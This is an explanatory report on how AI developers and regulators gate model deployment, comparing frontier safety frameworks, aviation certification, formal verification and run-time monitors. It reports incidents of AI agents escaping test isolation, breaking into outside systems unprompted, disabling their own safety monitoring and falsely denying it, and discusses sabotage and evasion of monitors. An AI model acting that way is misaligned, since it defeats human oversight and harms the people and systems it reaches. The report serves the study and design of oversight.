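Developers test models only periodically, so they need a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a training run would have needed without any improvement in methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, and the dangerous level would still be at least 1.5 times higher.

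This arithmetic works only if the tests show what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review after the policy's first year found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it dropped the fixed buffer from the next version of the policy. But for a year, the finding that a model was below the threshold had depended partly on unstated assumptions about the quality of the testing.

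When a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others restrict or monitor what the model does in use. Someone must then sign off. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Neither company gives an outside auditor a veto, so the decisions depend heavily on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

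OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows a gate in operation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical result, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so it now had to decide in a hurry. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and begun to monitor all use of Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A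 security incident, described below, was part of the reason. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting once it could no longer rule out the danger, rather than waiting for proof. But it completed all five steps without having to explain why Astra behaves as it does. That is reasonable for a threat like bioterrorism, where the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do and whether its filters block requests for it. It is less reasonable when the threat is the model's own conduct, because the developer then has to predict what the model will do unprompted in untested situations. An explanation of the mechanism behind the model's behavior would help with that more than another capability score.

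### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic came closest to making understanding a condition in 2023. Its first policy set out a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic classed its models of the time as level 2 and defined level 3. For level 4 it offered only "early thoughts" on what to require. These included an "affirmative case" that the company's models would not try, on their own initiative, to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Making that case would require progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluation.

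An affirmative case argues that a model is safe, rather than only reporting that tests found no danger. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it was generally impossible to get affirmative evidence that a model is safe. It also promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. Understanding a model was never strictly a condition, although these statements together seemed to mean that Anthropic might have to stop if interpretability failed to advance. The company called its ideas about level 4 a guess, and even on that guess a developer could have built most of its case on evaluations.

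By 2025 Anthropic required the affirmative case for models that reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning they could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

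Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped both the commitment to write an affirmative case and the language that had implied a pause. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. Most of the demanding requirements became recommendations, although the company kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public goals and not hard commitments.

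The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It recommends that developers whose models could automate AI research make "a strong argument" that these models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects the argument to combine limits on what the models can access, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. It warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis and could have manipulated the evidence, so it recommends a very high standard of proof. It does not recommend any particular level of understanding.

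Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold include interpretability. The company intends to carry out systematic alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability, wording that dates from version 3.0 of the policy. Interpretability is a goal here rather than a requirement, because the policy does not specify how much the assessors must explain or what happens if they can explain very little.

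Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. Doubling is more demanding than it sounds because growth compounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and two such years in one would mean growth of 9², or 81 times. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had estimated a few days earlier that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

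However, crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. If all its competitors can make strong arguments, it has promised to delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to do so.

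### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective-action problem. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company can't remove it by stopping. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Google similarly considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public when it judges whether a risk is acceptable.

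In 2023 Anthropic had taken the opposite position. A footnote in its first policy stated that the danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose the same danger. But even that version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened the exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the research organisation GovAI. The review also gives a second reason for the change. Under the old rules, a model that crossed a threshold triggered expensive precautions or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to find that no model had crossed it.

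Critics reply that a gate is supposed to burden the developer. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the point of the policy's old levels was to constrain Anthropic. He thinks a company can always produce a safety argument that it finds convincing if the release matters enough, and he objects that Anthropic will judge its own arguments. He adds that Anthropic's promises about competitors don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a close rival has weaker safety measures.

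Some critics regard the change as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, reports that Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in the essay that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not keep to similar commitments. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

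Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. They also like the risk reports, which cover some models that the public cannot use and explain why the company decided to go ahead. They still criticize Anthropic for evaluating its own work. They add that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everybody.

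The collective-action argument is a reasonable case against one company pausing alone, but a much weaker case against requiring that company to explain its model. Anthropic could keep the requirement to write an affirmative case, publish the result even when the case fails, and argue separately that it has to continue anyway. Readers would at least learn how much the company understands. Its risk reports may do some of this, but the policy doesn't require them to cover how well anyone can explain the model's behaviour.

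The argument doesn't apply to the network operator, because no reckless competitor will take over the district's switches if the manager waits a year before letting the agent disconnect customers. The controllers carry on as before, and the operator loses the money and time that the agent would have saved. An organisation that deploys a model can therefore set a stricter gate than the model's developer, and should not assume that the developer's standard is strict enough for its own use.

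### The three frameworks compared

OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models mainly as an alarm. Since August 2026, it has run classifiers on a monitored model's activations at every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) the model produces. When a classifier flags something, more powerful automated systems examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to either establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

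A classifier of this kind can detect an agent's misconduct without showing why the agent did it. In a control room, a fast agent could also carry out thousands of switching steps in an hour, so monitoring at this speed suits work whose effects build up slowly or that someone can undo.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people deliberately try to expose faults. It does not list explaining the model's behaviour as an approach, though an auditor might use an explanation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of the kind the company paused can continue. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

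Google already uses safety cases in its deployment gate to help assess the risk that remains after safeguards when a model reaches one of Google's critical capability levels. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to work around its overseers. A model at that level can pass if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. An explanation of the model's internals could support that conclusion well, but Google does not require one and admits that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

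| | What the developer has to show | Who decides | Understanding of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely (a recommendation to the industry, binding on Anthropic only in certain competitive situations) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust that oversees the company if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors' risks | Goal |
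| OpenAI, April 2025, with later additions | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Absent as a condition; activations used for monitoring |
| Google, April 2026 | An acceptable level of remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels | Internal governance bodies | Absent as a condition |

The manager therefore can't assume that anyone understands a model just because it was released. The developer has judged the risk acceptable, mostly from behavioural evidence and mostly with catastrophes in mind. A model could pass all these gates and still be a poor choice for switching power lines, because an outage in one rural district is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

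### What the gates missed

Anthropic was right to hold its 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, rather than only before public release, but the review missed the most worrying behaviour.

A one-day review is likely to miss rare behaviour however well the reviewers do it. Suppose that a model does something alarming once in 100,000 sessions, and that the reviewers get through 10,000. The chance that they see it at least once is

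1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

If staff then run 500,000 sessions over the next month, the chance that the fault appears at least once is more than 99 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.) Real work also involves passwords, deadlines and broken tools that the reviewers may not have thought of. The early months of internal use are the real test for faults like these. A short review can at best justify starting internal use with close monitoring and little authority for the model.

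In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills internally, with some safeguards reduced so that the models could show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

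The evaluation relied on the assumption that the isolation would hold even against the skills being tested. The same assumption failed in the Claude tests described earlier, when a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline models to the internet. A safety case would have to include this assumption as a written claim, supported by evidence such as the results of attempts to break out. The operator's trials need the same treatment. Before engineers give the agent its first task on a copy of the control system, they should check that no command from the copy can reach a live switch.

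OpenAI's monitoring had gaps as well. Before the incident, the company focused its monitoring on internal deployment of its frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It has since extended its monitoring requirement to all training and evaluation with tools for models above a certain capability level.

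By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June (*Fortune*, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). A few days later it described two cases that bear directly on Tier 5. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

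A developer needs to know why the agents removed the monitoring to predict when it will happen again. If the agents were merely over-persistent, they removed it because it kept them from finishing the task. Engineers should then expect the same behavior wherever a safeguard slows an agent down, and clearer instructions might fix it. If something in training had taught the agents to avoid scrutiny, they might remove monitoring even when it was not in their way, and clearer instructions might only teach them to hide it better. The false denial fits the second explanation more naturally, though a model can also give a wrong account of its own actions without meaning to deceive.

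OpenAI could prevent a repeat of the incident without knowing the answer, by removing the agents' ability to change the monitoring. This is usually the better first step, because engineers can do it in an afternoon and check that it worked. Removing that ability is harder when the agent's job is to maintain the monitoring system.

### Why a gate at public release is too late

A gate at public release can stop misuse by outsiders, who have no access to the model before then. It comes too late to prevent misconduct by the model itself, because the developer's staff may already have been using it for weeks or months. Staff also tend to give the model more authority than a customer would, and might let it edit training code, run experiments on the next model or maintain the tools that monitor other agents. Anthropic considers sabotage most plausible inside AI developers in the near term, because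 a model there could affect how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

Many of the safeguards that developers build for release, such as filters for questions about weapons, are designed to stop malicious users and do little to keep an agent within its instructions. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

Developers have begun to close the gap. In 2025 Google extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and its current framework applies to "high-risk" internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring in internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within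 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This informs the public but is not a gate, because the analysis can appear a month after the company recognises the risk.

An operator faces a similar problem. Its formal approval might apply only from the day the agent goes live in the control room, after engineers have already let it edit network diagrams and test scripts for six months. The manager should decide on a tier for that period too, and should first restrict the agent's access to anything that will later supply evidence about it.

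### What the law requires

Laws could make understanding a condition even though developers have not, but none of the main American laws or proposals appears to do so. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators would be well placed to examine internal use and could presumably ask for evidence from a model's internals. But none of the proposals, as Transformer reported them, requires a developer to explain its model, and none is law.

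The state laws largely require developers to write and publish their own gates. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors hold a developer to its own framework, they can establish whether it kept its commitments, but they will assess how well it understands its models only if it committed to understanding them.

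The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A code of practice specifies the details, including a safety report to the authorities. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, describes how the company meets these duties and California's. Developers can meet the European duties with test results and a reasoned argument about risk, without explaining the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

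The AI Act comes closer to requiring understanding in its separate rules for high-risk uses, which include AI systems that serve as safety components in the electricity supply. An agent that disconnects customers to prevent an overload could well count as one. The rules require the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. This is mostly what Dykstra calls behavioural understanding, and good documentation and training for the controllers might be enough to provide it. If the manager wants the developer to show why the model chooses one switching plan over another, the operator will have to write that requirement into its contract.

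## Certifying neural networks that control machines

AI developers mostly set their own requirements for giving a model authority, but a regulator has to certify an airliner before it carries passengers. The worse the effect of a possible failure, the more evidence the aircraft maker has to supply. The manager wants a similar rule, under which the required evidence rises with the agent's authority. For ordinary software, aviation's rule depends on engineers being able to explain every line of code, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network.

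### Rigour in proportion to consequence

An aircraft maker's engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the maker must develop any software that could cause it.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | What tests of the code must cover |
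|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Slightly more work or some inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set amount |
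| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | No set amount |

Engineers can estimate a hydraulic pump's failure rate from records of worn-out pumps. Software fails when an input triggers a design mistake, not because it wears out, and no feasible amount of testing can show that this happens less than once in a billion hours. Regulators therefore accept a disciplined development process in place of a software failure rate. They usually accept the process in a standard called DO-178C, which has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

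Many of these objectives concern tracing. If the network operator's old control program has the requirement "Never close a switch on a line where a crew is at work", an engineer must be able to point to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The engineer must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. If a line serves no requirement, someone has to justify it or delete it, because it might do something nobody wanted.

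Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the program opens a breaker only if a line is overloaded and a second supply is live. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

Tracing and coverage together come close to requiring that people understand the software, because somebody can explain why each line is there and what it does.

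### Why tracing and coverage fail for a trained network

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. The same code could steer an aircraft or sort photographs, depending on the weights. An engineer can trace the code to a requirement such as "multiply these matrices correctly", and a single input will run nearly all of it, so tests can reach full code coverage while leaving the network's behaviour almost untested.

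No requirement explains why a particular weight in a neural network is 0.38 rather than 0.41, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce an average error. Testers could instead check that every neuron has been both on and off during the tests. For a network of 300 neurons, a few dozen inputs might achieve this. But the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are on together, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

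In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) finds that AI differs most from traditional software in its low-level requirements and their verification. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", protection built into the system around the AI.

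### What aviation regulators propose instead

EASA has the most detailed proposal. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the AI can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time. At Level 3, advanced automation, the AI has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

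Level 1 matches Tier 1. A Level 2 system may act without prior approval, so it can be at Tier 3 or even Tier 4 if its actions are hard to undo. EASA's levels don't account for reversibility, but the agency separately rates the harm from a failure and adjusts its requirements to both the level and the harm rating. Using both is more useful to the manager than using a scale of autonomy alone.

EASA proposes replacing line-by-line tracing with "learning assurance", which concentrates on the data and the training process. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then checks that the data cover them. One way to check this is to divide the range of each input into intervals, so that the possible inputs form a grid of boxes, and count the examples in each box. For the network operator, the box for winter, peak load and three lines out of service might be empty.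 The developer also keeps the test data separate from the training data, tests the trained network under disturbances and in adverse conditions, and checks that converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware changed nothing important.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network might do in use than on its training data. One formula in the concept paper puts the gap, with probability 1 − δ, below

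√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how complex a pattern this type of network can fit. Take *d* as 13,000, which is about the number of weights in one of the small collision-avoidance networks described below and probably too low. With a million examples and δ at 5 per cent, the formula allows a gap of 26 percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data. Developers can instead get a bound from a large separate test set, but that brings them back to relying on a test record.

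EASA also requires explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produces its results. Pilots need enough of this information, early enough, to anticipate what the system will do. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more detail, including cause-and-effect links between inputs and outputs. This is closer to requiring understanding than anything in the AI developers' policies. But EASA accepts that opening the "AI black box" may not always be possible, and in that case it expects the applicant to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

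For now, EASA also limits how severe the consequences of a component's failure can be. It will accept no machine-learning component at software level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. Components that learn without labelled data can go no higher than level D. EASA refuses networks that continue to learn in service.

As of late 2026, none of this was a binding general rule, although EASA was already applying its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions.

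| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act | Published in November 2025; still a proposal in September 2026 |
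| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development and certification of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Draft opened for comment in August 2025; publication planned for June 2026 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap | Principles and plans for assuring the safety of AI | First version published in 2024 |

EASA had planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's September 2026 conference paper listed neither that proposal nor a final rule.

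The joint standard comes from a committee that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gives the June target. The standard may be late, since EASA's conference paper doesn't mention it. EUROCAE plans supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The FAA has committed to less than EASA. In its roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The roadmap also gives no dates for its milestones (Weitering 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*), whereas EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its own.

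### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes prove how a small network behaves, which is better than relying on assurance of the training process. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

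Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

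Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that left infinitely many inputs untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can cover all of them. The program takes a property, such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close and directly ahead", and searches for an input that violates it. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

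The difficulty comes from the neurons, which in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes max(0, *x*), so it passes a positive number on unchanged (it is "on") and turns a negative one into zero (it is "off"). Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input violates the property. But each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives far too many combinations to check them all.

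A tiny network shows why a solver can skip most of them. Let it compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 1.5. The solver splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is on, *x* is at least 0. The second ReLU must then output 0, so the total is *x*, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, *x* is at most 0. The total is then −*x*, which is also at most 1.

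Two cases prove the property for every input, and the solver never has to split on the second ReLU.

Reluplex puts off even these splits. It first allows a ReLU's input and output to mismatch, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into an on case and an off case only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of values each neuron can take, which often shows that a ReLU can only be on or only off. Katz and colleagues often found that once about a tenth of the ReLUs had been split, the rest were settled.

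They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
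| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

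The proofs are impressive, but they cover only what a network advises at a single moment. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. They also say that Reluplex's rounded arithmetic does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

The manager can learn the most from the property that 35 networks violated. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because they tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. The last violation listed was a real fault, a disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also found it, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining.

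For the properties it covers, a proof of this kind is better than an explanation because it holds for every input in the stated range. But it doesn't help anyone understand the network, such as why it turns right.

### Why verification gets hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on that input, but finding an input that violates the property is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check.

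They showed this by turning a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can check a clause:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

Here *y* is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not *c*" is 1 − *c*. The network adds up the *y* values of all *n* clauses, and the sum reaches *n* only if every clause holds. Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a way to do that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

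The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for particular networks. Solvers have also improved a great deal. Some of the original runs on the ACAS Xu networks took days. The annual competition for verification programs still uses these networks, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that entrants now get 116 seconds for each property.

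The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Programs had to prove that it gives a particular picture the same label when a single pixel changes or, in the hardest cases, when all 150,528 input values change slightly. A program that ran out of time scored nothing, so a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that anyone verified it. Some open language models have about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as the image classifier.

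Language models are also transformers, a more complicated type of network. The competition's image-recognition transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The language task used a classifier with about 4,000 parameters to sort sentences that a separate language model had turned into numbers. The proof did not cover the language model.

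Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In figures from Ladner and colleagues, the best network trained this way correctly labelled 85 per cent of a standard set of small pictures, whereas ordinary networks typically reach about 95 per cent. A verifier could prove for only 60 per cent of the pictures that the label was right and would stay the same after a tiny change to the pixels.

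Verifiers also have bugs, so the competition checks them with artificial problems whose answers are known. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. The second-place program was written in two months, mostly by Anthropic's Claude. A manager who receives a proof should ask whether a second, independent program reached the same result.

For the network operator, formal verification is realistic for small components. One set of competition problems uses neural networks that predict settings for a power grid and have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. The verifier has to show that when demand varies within a stated range, the predicted settings don't break limits on voltage, generation or line load by more than a set tolerance. The operator could ask for a similar proof about a neural network that regulates voltage, but it can't get one about the language model that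 drafts switching plans.

### Run-time assurance

When nobody can verify a network, engineers can pair it with a monitor and a simple backup controller that they can verify. In this approach, called run-time assurance, the monitor tracks the system while the network operates it. If the system approaches the edge of a safe range, the monitor switches control to the backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an early version, the Simplex architecture.

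The F-16 fighter has a system of this type that supervises a person. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, perhaps after blacking out in a hard turn, a computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers had to know how quickly an F-16 can climb away, but they didn't need to understand how the pilot thinks.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Say an overhead line must not get hotter than 75°C, and no command the agent can give heats it by more than 1.5°C a minute. The monitor reads the temperature once a minute to within 1°C, and the backup needs three minutes to reduce the load. In the worst case, the line heats up for one minute before the next reading and three more while the backup works, so the monitor should take over at

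75 − 1.5 × (1 + 3) − 1 = 68°C

The argument for safety then needs evidence about the heating rate, the thermometer and the backup. It needs no evidence about why the agent does anything, and it would hold even if the agent were trying to melt the line. The operator can therefore give the agent authority over the load on that line without understanding the model. (The figures are illustrative.)

Formal verification can help with the small parts of such a design. In another set of problems in Ladner and colleagues' competition, the task is to prove that a controlled system that starts in a safe region can never leave it. These systems have only two to six variables and networks of a few thousand parameters, but a backup controller might need no more than that.

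Run-time assurance has several weaknesses:

- It needs a safe range that instruments can measure. A thermometer can show that a line is too hot, but no instrument shows that a switching plan is unwise.
- It needs a safe fallback. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, and a backup that protects a line by cutting off a village may harm somebody who depends on electricity.
- A cautious monitor may take over so often that the agent is hardly worth having.
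- It fails if the agent can change the monitor, so it can't justify Tier 5 authority over the monitor itself.

Regulators may also give less credit for this protection than engineers would like. In aviation, a component can sometimes have a lower software level if an independent component would catch its failures. EASA's 2024 concept paper rules out such reductions for machine-learning components for now. Taken literally, this would keep a network out of any function where its failure would be catastrophic without the monitor, however good the monitor is. This precaution is defensible while experience is limited, but it removes much of the incentive to build the monitor.

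### How approval can survive retraining

Certification traditionally applies to one fixed version of a product. Developers retrain networks often, and requiring a full review each time would either stop improvements or encourage people to avoid it.

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

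A plan for the network operator's agent might allow retraining on new outages from the same district. The retrained version would have to pass a fixed test, draft plans alongside the controllers for a month and be easy to replace with the old one. The plan would not cover a new district, new tools or a different underlying model.

It should also limit the number of attempts. If an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, and the developer tries twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

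1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

if the results are independent. EASA warns of a related problem in its concept paper: when developers go back and change a network after seeing its test results, they may need a new test set.

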